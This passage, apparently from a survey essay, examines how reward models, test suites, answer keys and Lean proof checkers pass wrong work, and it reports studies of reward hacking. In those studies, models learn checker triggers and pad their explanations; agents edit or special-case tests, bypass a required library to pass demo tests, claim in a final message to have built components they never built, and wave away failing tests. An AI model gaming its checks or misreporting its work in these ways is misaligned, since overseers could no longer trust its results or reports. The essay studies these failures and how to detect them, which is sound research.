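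The decline also shows that the smaller model's errors weren't just independent, normally distributed noise added to the gold score. With that kind of noise, the gold score would have risen by a fixed fraction of each gain in the smaller model's score. The errors may have had heavier tails or been related to the quality of the answers.

Later work casts further doubt on the penalty. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a 2024 proof that when rewards have heavy tails, some model always has an arbitrarily high proxy score, a small penalty and a low true score. The 2022 experiments gave weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well. But in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that accuracy before training is only a rough guide to how well a reward model works in training. One checklist-based judge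 was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark, but training with it produced better language models.

The gold standard in the 2022 study was itself a reward model, so the curves show how far one model's scores drift from another's, and people might have disagreed with both sets of scores.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check scores the model's attempts. A common method has the model write several answers to each problem, and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely in future. If the check errs at random, it will sometimes reward a wrong answer, but it will reward a different kind of wrong answer next time. On average, a correct answer scores 1 minus the false-fail rate and a wrong one scores the false-pass rate. The difference between them is

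*J* = 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate

As long as *J* is positive, correct answers earn higher rewards on average, so the model should still learn, but more slowly. In an experiment reported by Gupta and Joshi, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which made *J* 0.2. The model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct.

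Some models tolerate less noise. In the same experiment, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed, although *J* was still 0.4. Another study in the survey found that reversing rewards for whole groups of answers did little harm at rates up to 15%, but reversing them for 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3 to 5 points.

A check's systematic errors depend on some feature of the answer, so a model can learn to produce that feature. In a controlled experiment with arithmetic problems, which Gupta and Joshi attribute to Egashira and colleagues, the check accepted wrong answers that contained a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the model ended up solving 0.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", the model levelled off at 64%. A third trigger worked only half the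 time, and the model did not learn to use it.

Models also find such triggers when nobody has planted them. In another study, a language model checked the answers, and it tended to accept phrases that introduce reasoning even when no reasoning followed. By the end of training, 94% of the answers consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors that real test suites already contain, unlike the arithmetic experiment, where researchers planted the errors. Zhang registered the main analyses before collecting the data, and trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 exercises from MBPP. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per exercise, and five used only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per exercise. Each run lasted 400 training steps.

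Training scores were 8.37 percentage points higher on the original tests than on the extra tests. But on 292 exercises the models had not trained on, the two kinds of run ended only 0.20 points apart. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable. Zhang scored these exercises with the larger test sets, which if anything should have favoured the models trained on such tests. Experiments with two other small models led to the same conclusion.

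The false passes inflated the score without making the models measurably worse, and the models do not seem to have learned to produce them. The share of false passes among rewarded programs did not grow, even when Zhang continued training to 800 steps. The untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. On the exercise with the most persistent false passes, all 55 wrong programs differed from one another.

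Part of the explanation is that a false pass and a correct program get the same reward, so when a group contains both, the reward doesn't favour the false pass. However, in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false pass, so only false passes were rewarded. The models therefore had a chance to learn from the check's errors, and larger models or models trained for longer might learn more from them. On held-out exercises with weak tests, the models trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse. This is only weak evidence of harm, because five exercises accounted for 60% of the difference and it did not clearly recur in the other two models.

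Zhang also checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that only 48% were wrong, with a confidence interval from 36% to 61%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty tests, inputs that the exercise did not allow, and time limits. Stroebl and colleagues probably overcounted false passes on MBPP for the same reason, although they left out 28 exercises whose extra tests were clearly broken.

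### When the true score is known

Zhang's stricter tests could also be wrong. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, designed a task where a computer can work out the true score exactly. A model has to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, such as one to use a tool. Each request has ten features, including the user's role and past violations. There are only 124,416 combinations, so a computer can go through them all and find which features decided the outcome. The true score rewards explanations that name those features and no others.

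The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each of several checks. Its true score started at 0.731 on rules it had not seen. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Check | How it can go wrong | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | It can't | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Do the named features settle the decision? | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.667 and 0.639 |
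| Does the explanation name the deciding features? | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Is the decision right? | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Random error on 5% of features | No pattern | 0.821 |
| Random error on 15% of features | No pattern | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Random error on 30% of features | No pattern | 0.641 |
| Exact score, but with one rule missing | Misjudges cases that depend on that rule | 0.875 and 0.840 |
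| A language model picks out the named features | Occasionally misreads the explanation | 0.865 |

The second check is easy to game, because a list of every feature always determines the decision. In one run, the average number of features the model named rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other, the check's score on new rules reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The check that looked only at the decision failed because the model already got the decisions right. Nearly all of its explanations received full marks, and in 137 of the 150 steps their scores were identical, so the model had nothing to learn from.

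Random errors also did harm here. Each explanation has ten features, so an error rate of 15% per feature affects about 80% of explanations, and the model ended up roughly as bad as the one that had learned to pad its lists. But a developer would have had some warning, because scores on the noisy check fell too, whereas the padded lists scored almost perfectly on the check that rewarded them.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each check gave the worse of two explanations a higher score. The check that tests only whether the named features settle the decision did so 21% of the time. The check with a missing rule gave many explanations the wrong score but usually kept them in the right order, and training on it did no harm. For the same rate of wrong orderings, the shortfall relative to training on the exact score was 2.3 times as large with checks that overrated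 explanations as with checks that underrated them.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The researchers repeated the padding experiment in ten further runs with other software, models and settings. All ten showed some damage, and in seven it was more than twice its standard error, but it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. They tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it. The task is also narrow, and they trained no model larger than four billion parameters.

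The two studies, which seem to disagree about whether systematic false passes do harm, involved different kinds of error. In one, naming more features raised the score on every request, so a model could learn to do it as a general habit. In Zhang's, the false passes depended on gaps in the tests for particular exercises, and a wrong program that passes because of one gap is usually of no use on the next exercise. That would explain why only one of the two groups of models learned to exploit its check.

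### What limits gaming

A check can pass many more wrong solutions on some exercises than on others. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each exercise and counted the false passes, meaning programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count flagged 77 of the 250 training exercises. During training, 46% of the rewarded programs on those exercises were false passes, compared with 2% on the others. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the rewarded false passes.

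A check's false-pass rate also depends on the solver. In one study from the survey, a check rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were more plausible. An audit that uses today's model may therefore underestimate the false-pass rate for the next one.

To game a check, a solver must also be able to find the solutions the check gets wrong. Sometimes this is easy. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, wrote deliberately faulty checks for simple tasks, and picking answers at random from a fixed list produced a false pass within four tries every time. In other cases the solver needs some skill first. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained a weak version of the model Phi-3.5-mini on the check that rewards padding, the training did no detectable damage. After more preparatory training raised the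 model's starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, training on the same check did clear damage. Some coding agents have even learned to overwrite the tests.

A model can also inherit a trick from another model. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained six models on examples written by another model, then gave them reinforcement learning. Only 1.2% of the examples contained gaming, but two of the six models began to game the check within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true scores collapsed.

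Stronger selection makes the solver find and repeatedly exploit more of the check's errors. Stopping early helps if the true score rises at first, as it did in the reward-model experiments of 2022, but the developer needs another measure to know when to stop. Deciding how closely to tie people's pay to measured results raises a similar problem.

Occasional use of a better check is not always enough. In the arithmetic experiments, when learning would otherwise have levelled off, switching to an error-free check on every tenth step meant that it was only delayed. When the model would otherwise have collapsed, it needed the error-free check on every second step, and even then it kept producing the trigger.

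## Checking a program against tests

A program test consists of an input and a *test oracle*, which is whatever decides whether the program's output for that input is right. Usually the oracle is a stored answer. Suppose a function must determine whether a year is a leap year, and the tests expect "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for 2023. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests. But century years are leap years only if they're divisible by 400, so the function is wrong about 1900.

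Adding 1900 to the tests catches that function, but not one that treats 1900 as the only exception and so gets 2100 wrong. A lookup table, like the library program with its ten stored answers, passes any list of tests that its author has seen.

The rule that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4 is wrong for only three years in every 400, and right for every year from 1901 to 2099. Testing it on the birth years of living people would never reveal the mistake. A tester could try every year instead, since a computer can check ten thousand of them in a moment, but most programs have too many possible inputs for that. A function of two 64-bit whole numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 10²² years.

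Unless someone can write a formal proof, which covers all inputs at once, testers have to try a sample of inputs and trust that a program that handles those correctly will also handle the rest. This trust is fairly reasonable when a careful programmer wrote the program from the rule it should follow and tested it afterwards, but much less reasonable when someone kept changing the program until it passed.

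### When nobody knows the right answer

An almanac can supply the answers for a leap-year program, but many programs have no such reference. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker, in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if deciding whether its output is right is too difficult in practice. These programs are the hardest cases of the test oracle problem. People write some of them to find answers they don't know, such as the stresses in a new bridge design. Others produce more output than anyone could check.

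One way to check a program is to have a second team write the same program and compare the outputs, but the two teams may make the same mistakes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written versions of a program had correlated failures.

Testers can also check a property that every correct program must have. For example, any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years, so a tester can check a program's count without knowing which years are leap years. A program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year fails because it counts 100. But a function that labels the first 97 years of every 400-year cycle as leap years passes this check and still gets 144 of the 400 years wrong.

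Stored answers can also be wrong. A tester who believes that century years are never leap years will expect "no" for 2000, so her test will reject every correct function.

### Tests that reject correct programs

False fails of this kind are common in the tests that AI companies have used to compare their models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model reads a report of a bug or a missing feature and changes the project's code, without seeing the tests used to grade the change. The project's developers wrote those tests to go with their own solution to the same problem.

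OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

| Fault | Share of the 138 audited problems | Share of all 500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that the description leaves open | 35.5% (49) | 9.8% |
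| Tests require features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% (26) | 5.2% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% (7) | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% (82) | 16.4% |

The figures in the last column are minimums, because the audit left out the other 362 problems. Those problems probably contain fewer faults of this kind, since o3 usually solved them.

In one case, the tests used a helper function that the developers had happened to add, but its name did not appear in the problem description. A correct solution that lacked the function, or gave it a different name, failed before its behaviour was tested. The developers had written those tests to confirm their own change, not to grade other people's. Three experts reviewed every problem when OpenAI put the set together in 2024, and they missed these faults.

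False fails also gave an advantage to models that remembered the answer. The projects are public, and all the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, so an otherwise correct solution would have failed without it. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

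OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers who reviewed the same tasks found 249 broken (34.1%).

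In some of these tasks, the tests instead passed incorrect solutions because they checked too little of the requested feature. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, while the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%.

By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 27.4% are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so some of the passes must have been on broken tasks. Those passes may have come from weak tests, from lucky guesses about unstated requirements, or from memory, and we can't tell which from the score.

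### Tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) counts false passes without judging each solution. It alters the tests to contradict the task description, so no program can both follow the description and pass. One version changes a single expected answer, and the other adds a test that requires a different answer for an input that is already tested. The benchmark includes 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 103 short programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench.

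The models had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a wrong test. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, nevertheless passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the puzzles with one changed answer. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised a test and treated it as a special case, or that interfered with how the test compared values.

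GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the puzzles with contradictory tests under looser instructions, but on only 1% under the strictest. On the SWE-bench problems, stricter instructions lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting it hand the task back to a person worked better there, lowering the rate to 9%. This option also helped with o3, but made much less difference to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 therefore seems to have cheated in large part because it had no other way to finish.

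Zhong and colleagues also had two Claude models try to recognise successful cheating from the records. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench problems. In one case they missed, the agent said it was keeping the code compatible with older software, although the task was to replace the old behaviour.

These models date from 2025, and the newer Claude models in the experiment already cheated less than an older one. The experiment also can't measure how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution exists. Difficulty doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the cheating, though, because the models cheated more on problems whose original versions were easy.

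### Larger programs

In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents had to write 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a 1,500-line program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, they could see tests that checked the required features one at a time. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might sort records into groups and another might join two tables, while a hidden test did both in one query. Every task had an honest solution, since a reference program passed all the visible and hidden tests.

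The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but often far fewer of the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points for programs whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those with more than 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap across runs grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length. However, length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the real cause is the number of ways features can interact, which grows much faster than the number of features.

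One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. It wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a table of the correct outputs for the visible test programs, like the lookup table for leap years. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

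Such tricks were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database built this way passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, though they say agents like this one weren't cheating on purpose. Part of the gap may exist only because combining features is difficult. When the agents could also see tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and hardly changed on several others.

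Stronger models had smaller gaps, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more. The results are compatible. A stronger model is more likely to write a program that really works, which makes the gap smaller on tasks where such a program is possible. It is probably also better at finding a way to cheat when cheating is the only way to pass.

### A demo in place of a library

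Tests can also miss part of a request altogether. In *Building to the Test*, Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to write a library, which is code that other programmers can reuse. The library had to provide a table for web pages that lets users select rows, sort them and resize the columns. Such a table already existed for React, a system for building web pages, and the agents had to reproduce it for another system, Angular. They could read and run the original, so its behaviour served as the specification. Both agents used GitHub's Copilot CLI, one with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

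The researchers had 222 tests that operated the table in a browser and compared its behaviour with the original's. A browser can't show a library by itself, so the tests ran on a demo, a small web application that was supposed to use it. Each agent did the task three times under each of three conditions, which makes 18 runs:

- *No access.* The agent knew nothing of the tests, and the researchers ran them afterwards.
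- *Access with a warning.* The agent could run the tests as often as it liked. It saw their names and whether they passed, but not their code. The instructions told it to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal".
- *Access without a warning.* The instructions left out that sentence and some of the advice on how to work.

All the agents were told to build reusable parts rather than one large demo. Ma and colleagues checked whether they had by examining four features: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard. They counted a feature as bypassing the library if the demo's own code did the work.

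| | Claude: tests passed, of 222 | Claude: features bypassing the library, of 4 | GPT-5.5: tests passed, of 222 | GPT-5.5: features bypassing the library, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Access with a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Access without a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

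Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. They had checked their work with small tests of their own, which didn't cover most of what happens when a user clicks and drags. Agents with access used the tests in eleven runs, all of which ended with 221 or 222 passes, but in seven of those runs at least one feature bypassed the library. In the GPT-5.5 run that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them.

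Twenty features bypassed the library. The library had no working code for eight of them. It had working code for the other twelve, but the demo used its own copy instead.

Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the library's code for a feature with code that did nothing (an ablation) and rerunning the tests. In all twelve cases, the agent's demo passed exactly as many tests as before. In three comparison cases, where the demo did use the library, tests began to fail. For example, one Claude run and one GPT-5.5 run had each passed all 29 resizing tests. After the change, the Claude run passed only 17, while the GPT-5.5 run still passed all 29.

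The high scores were possible because the tests checked only the demo, where a column resizes the same way whichever code does it. The agent could tell from a failed test's name which behaviour to fix, but not where the code belonged. Some agents' notes show them working towards the tests, and one planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Saving effort can't be the whole explanation, because in the twelve cases with unused code the agent had written the feature twice.

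Anyone who read only the final messages would have missed the problem. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, but the agent's final message said it had built reusable table components.

Claude's demos used the library for all four features in four of the six runs with access, including all three with the warning, whereas GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in every run where it used the tests, with or without the warning. But access affected Claude's work even when its demos used the library. The three libraries it wrote without access each came with a file for publishing the library and 10 or 11 files of Claude's own tests. None of its six runs with access produced a publishing file or test files.

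This was one task with three runs per condition, and each model had its own default instructions and tools, so the models alone may not explain the difference. The comparison with the runs without access is also less reliable than it looks in the table. Those libraries came without a demo that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote demos for them and made these use the library. One of the six had no code of its own for moving with the arrow keys, but the audit didn't count this against it. The ablation avoids this problem because the agents wrote the demos it used.

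The request was for a reusable library, but work that didn't include one passed the tests, so these were false passes. Ma and colleagues don't regard the result as reward hacking, because the agents never saw the tests' code and, as they rightly note, a correct library would have passed every test.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

Agents often have no outside tests and rely on the ones they write themselves. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' own tests with hidden outside tests. Ten agents, including some that used the recent models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, built 73 software features over a total of 263 stages. At each stage, the agent received a new specification and extended its own earlier code. It never learned how it had done on the hidden tests.

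An agent's own passing tests were almost no evidence that its code was right. The last tests that the agent ran itself passed in 73.8% of stages, and in 52.7% of those stages its code also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. The code passed the hidden tests in 45.2% of stages where the agent's last tests had failed, and in 50.4% of all stages. Passing tests were least reliable after a stage that had already gone wrong, when only 24.5% of the stages that ended with passing tests also passed the hidden ones.

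An agent that misreads a specification will probably make the same mistake in the code and in the tests, so the faulty code passes. Sion and April compare this to the correlated failures that Knight and Leveson found. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests had passed and had exercised every requirement, but the hidden tests had failed. The agents could have known the violated requirement in all 60 stages. The specification stated it outright in 34, it followed from the specification in 12, and it followed from the existing code in 14.

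The agents also paid little attention to failures. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, they said the failure was unrelated to their work or older than it. They had first run the test on the old code, to see whether it already failed there, in only 23 of those 321 stages.

### One model, three scores

False passes can make it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on METR's set of software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, and the estimate depended on how it treated attempts that involved cheating.

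| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is sensible for judging whether the model did the work, but it may underestimate what the model can do, since the model might have completed some of the tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success ignores the aim of the tasks. Leaving the attempts out discards results on some of the longest tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. R&D World quotes METR as saying that it considers none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

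All three estimates also depend on how well METR detected cheating, because an attempt that nobody recognised as cheating counts as a success in every row of the table.

### What better tests can catch

The most common remedies are to write more tests, hide them from the solver, choose inputs at random, and isolate the grader by running the final tests where the solver can't change them. Each prevents some false passes but not others.

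| | A missed case ("divisible by 4") | Stored answers | Altered tests | A requirement that no test observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More visible tests | Caught if a test covers the case | Remain | Remain | Remains |
| Hidden tests | Caught if a test covers the case | Caught, unless the answers leak | Caught if the agent can't reach the tests | Remains |
| Random inputs | Caught if the case comes up | Caught | Remain | Remains |
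| Isolated grader | Remains | Remain | Caught | Remains |

Adding tests helps most when the people writing them know where mistakes are likely. If a leap-year program only checks whether the year is divisible by 4, a single test of 1900 will reveal the mistake, but a thousand tests of years since 1901 won't. Programmers often judge a set of tests by how much of the program's code it runs, but Sion and April cite research showing that this is only weakly related to how many faults the tests find, after accounting for the number of tests. A better method is to plant faults in a correct program and see whether the tests catch them. Adding tests also makes it more likely that one of them expects the wrong answer, and it doesn't always lead agents to write better programs, as with the compiler in *SpecBench*.

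Hiding the tests defeats the lookup table, because its author doesn't know which years to include. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary problems because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Hiding the tests also makes unreasonable ones, like those in SWE-bench Verified, a bigger problem, because solvers can't see what the tests require and so can't tell why good work failed.

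Hidden tests also lose some of their secrecy each time the solver learns a result. A programmer who can submit the leap-year function repeatedly and sees "1900: failed" can infer the expected answer, because there are only two possible answers. The 222 tests of the Angular table were hidden in this limited sense, and Claude ran them between 35 and 114 times in the runs with access. The agents in Wang and colleagues' study learned nothing from the hidden tests, so they couldn't work towards them.

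Nobody, including the tester, can know random inputs in advance, so a program that only looks up stored answers fails almost at once. But a program that is wrong only in rare cases may pass many random tests. For example, a leap-year program that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 is wrong for 3 years in every 400. Testing it on a hundred random years would reveal the mistake only 53% of the time, and a 90% chance requires 306 years. Random testing is very unlikely to find a mistake that affects one input in a billion.

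The tester also needs an oracle that works for any input, since nobody can store the answers beforehand. When the task is to rewrite an existing program, as with the table for Angular, the old program can supply the answers. For a new program, the tester may only be able to check properties, like the 97 leap years, which some wrong programs will also have.

Isolating the grader prevents only tampering. When Zhong and colleagues let the agents read the tests but not change them, the agents did about as well on the ordinary problems as before. Cheating fell most for models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly edited the tests. But an agent that can read a test can still write code that detects it, and models that had cheated this way continued to do so.

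Tests written by someone other than a program's author help catch misreadings and oversights. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small programs and compared tests from two agents. The first had written the program or checked it for itself, while the second started afresh from the specification. The second agent's tests caught more of the faults, though occasionally one expected the wrong answer. Using a model from a different company for the second agent did not improve the results further. This is reassuring for developers with access to only one model, but three programs are too few to show that two copies of a model rarely share a misunderstanding.

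None of this would have revealed the missing Angular library, because every test checked only the demo. Maintainers may also reject code that is badly written or doesn't suit the project, even if it passes every test. Some of these requirements can be turned into automatic checks once somebody thinks of them. Ma and colleagues wrote a script that searches for places where the demo uses the library, and a developer could run it on every submission. An agent trying to pass the script could call the library once and ignore the result. Disabling the library's code and rerunning the tests would expose that trick, because the tests would still pass.

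## Checking a proof by machine

Tests cover only a sample of a program's inputs, but a proof can cover all of them. A proof assistant is a program for writing such proofs and checking them step by step. Lean, which OpenAI and many mathematicians use, checks theorems about numbers and claims about programs in the same way.

To prove by machine that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first writes a *formal statement* of the claim: for all whole numbers *m*, *n*, *a* and *b*, if *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*, then there is a whole number *c* with *m* + *n* = 2*c*. Then a person or an AI system supplies a *proof term*, an expression that records every step of the argument. Here the term gives *a* + *b* as the value of *c* and uses the distributive law to show that 2*a* + 2*b* equals 2(*a* + *b*). Instead of writing the term in full, people usually write short commands from which Lean builds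 it.

A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, checks that each step in the term follows the rules and that the result is exactly the formal statement. If the term had given *ab* as the value of *c*, the kernel would have rejected it. The rest of Lean is much larger, but a mistake there shouldn't let a false theorem through, because whatever it produces still has to pass the kernel. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

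Lean accepts a few statements, called *axioms*, without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones. But anyone can declare more, including the claim they are supposed to prove, and one false axiom is enough to prove anything. Lean also lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing step, which it treats as another axiom. When OpenAI released Lean proofs of ten results in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that they contained no "sorry" and took this to mean that every step was verified. But an extra axiom could also hide a gap. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a proof depends on, so a reader can quickly check for both.

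The kernel could also have a bug. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) describes such bugs as rare in decades of use, and independent checkers can recheck a Lean proof. A Lean file can also run its own code while Lean is reading it, so someone could write a file that tampers with the result. As with tests, the remedy is to isolate the checker, in this case by sending the finished proof term to a fresh copy of the kernel.

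The kernel can check that a program halts, despite Turing's theorem, because the proof's author supplies the reason and the kernel doesn't have to find it. If a program calls itself on a shorter list each time, for example, the author can cite the length of the list, which can't keep shrinking for ever. But some correct programs may have no proof that anyone can find.

### Answer keys

An answer key is a much cruder check than a proof checker. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which matches the key. Crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. The method's success on 16/64 is a false pass if the aim was to teach a pupil, or train a model, to simplify fractions, though not if the aim was only to find the value of 16/64.

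Lean would reject the pupil's rule if she stated it as a theorem, since it fails for 12/24. But if she stated only that 16/64 equals 1/4, the kernel would accept any valid proof of that, without checking the crossing-out she used to get the answer.

The solution to many problems is an argument, so there is no short answer to compare with a key. Terence Tao, a mathematician, thought in June 2025 that this would hold back training on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. A month later, OpenAI reported a gold-medal score for an experimental model, after three former medalists had graded its written proofs. Research problems need graders with rarer expertise. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers ten such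 problems, that it is hard to establish whether a proof is correct without expert review.

A formal proof needs no graders, but someone has to write it in Lean. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that was not yet available in Lean. AI systems now do much of this work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports the company's figures of about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

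### A sorting program that returns nothing

The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, which may not express what its author meant. Suppose the library wants a proof that its sorting program works, and someone writes the statement "for every list of names, the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no names out of order. The proof is very short, and the kernel correctly accepts it. The statement also has to require the output to contain the same names as the input, and there are several ways to write that requirement incorrectly.

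| What the formal statement requires | A wrong program that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Always returns an empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | Repeats the first name until the list is long enough |
| It is in order, and every name in either list is also in the other | Lists two members called Ann Lee only once |
| It is in order, and every name occurs as often as in the input | None: each list of names has only one possible output |

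Even the last version sets no limit on running time. A program could satisfy it by trying every order until it found the right one, and twenty names have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. "In order" also needs a definition. Computers often compare letters by their character codes, which puts Zoe before adam and Émile after both.

Amrollahi and colleagues give a real example of a statement that code could satisfy by doing nothing. A derangement of a list is a reordering that leaves no item in its old place. A function for generating derangements in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. Given the list 1, 0, it therefore accepted 1, 0, which moves nothing. The researchers' formal statement requires every candidate that the function accepts to be a derangement. The repaired code satisfies this and the faulty code doesn't,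 but code that rejected every candidate would satisfy it too. The researchers deliberately didn't require the function to accept every derangement, because they only wanted to separate the faulty code from the repair. If someone trained a model on that statement alone, code that rejected everything would get full marks.

Lean's conventions can also mislead people. The statement "some number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics, but it is easy to prove in Lean by choosing *x* = 0, because Lean defines division by zero to give 0. Other statements are *vacuous*, meaning they apply to nothing. For example, any program gives the right answer for every year divisible by 400 but not by 4, because there are no such years.

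A statement about software must also describe the computer correctly. Java's standard method for searching a sorted list had a bug for nearly a decade. It added two positions in the list, and in a very long list the sum could exceed the largest number that Java's ordinary integers can hold. Amrollahi and colleagues use this as an example of a bug that tests miss and a specification catches. But the specification catches it only if it models Java's limited integers. The faulty method can be proved correct if the proof uses whole numbers with no largest value.

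### Should coding benchmarks require proofs?

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that benchmarks for AI coding should require proofs as well as tests, since no finite set of tests can rule out a mistake on an untested input. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 the specifications from Verina and VeriBench, two sets of small programming tasks in Lean. When a model's program compiled and passed the tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove that the program met its specification. If those failed, it had up to 50 more to disprove this by finding an input on which the program violated the specification.

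| Outcome | Claude, Verina (189 tasks) | GPT-5.1, Verina (189 tasks) | Claude, VeriBench (153 tasks) | GPT-5.1, VeriBench (153 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
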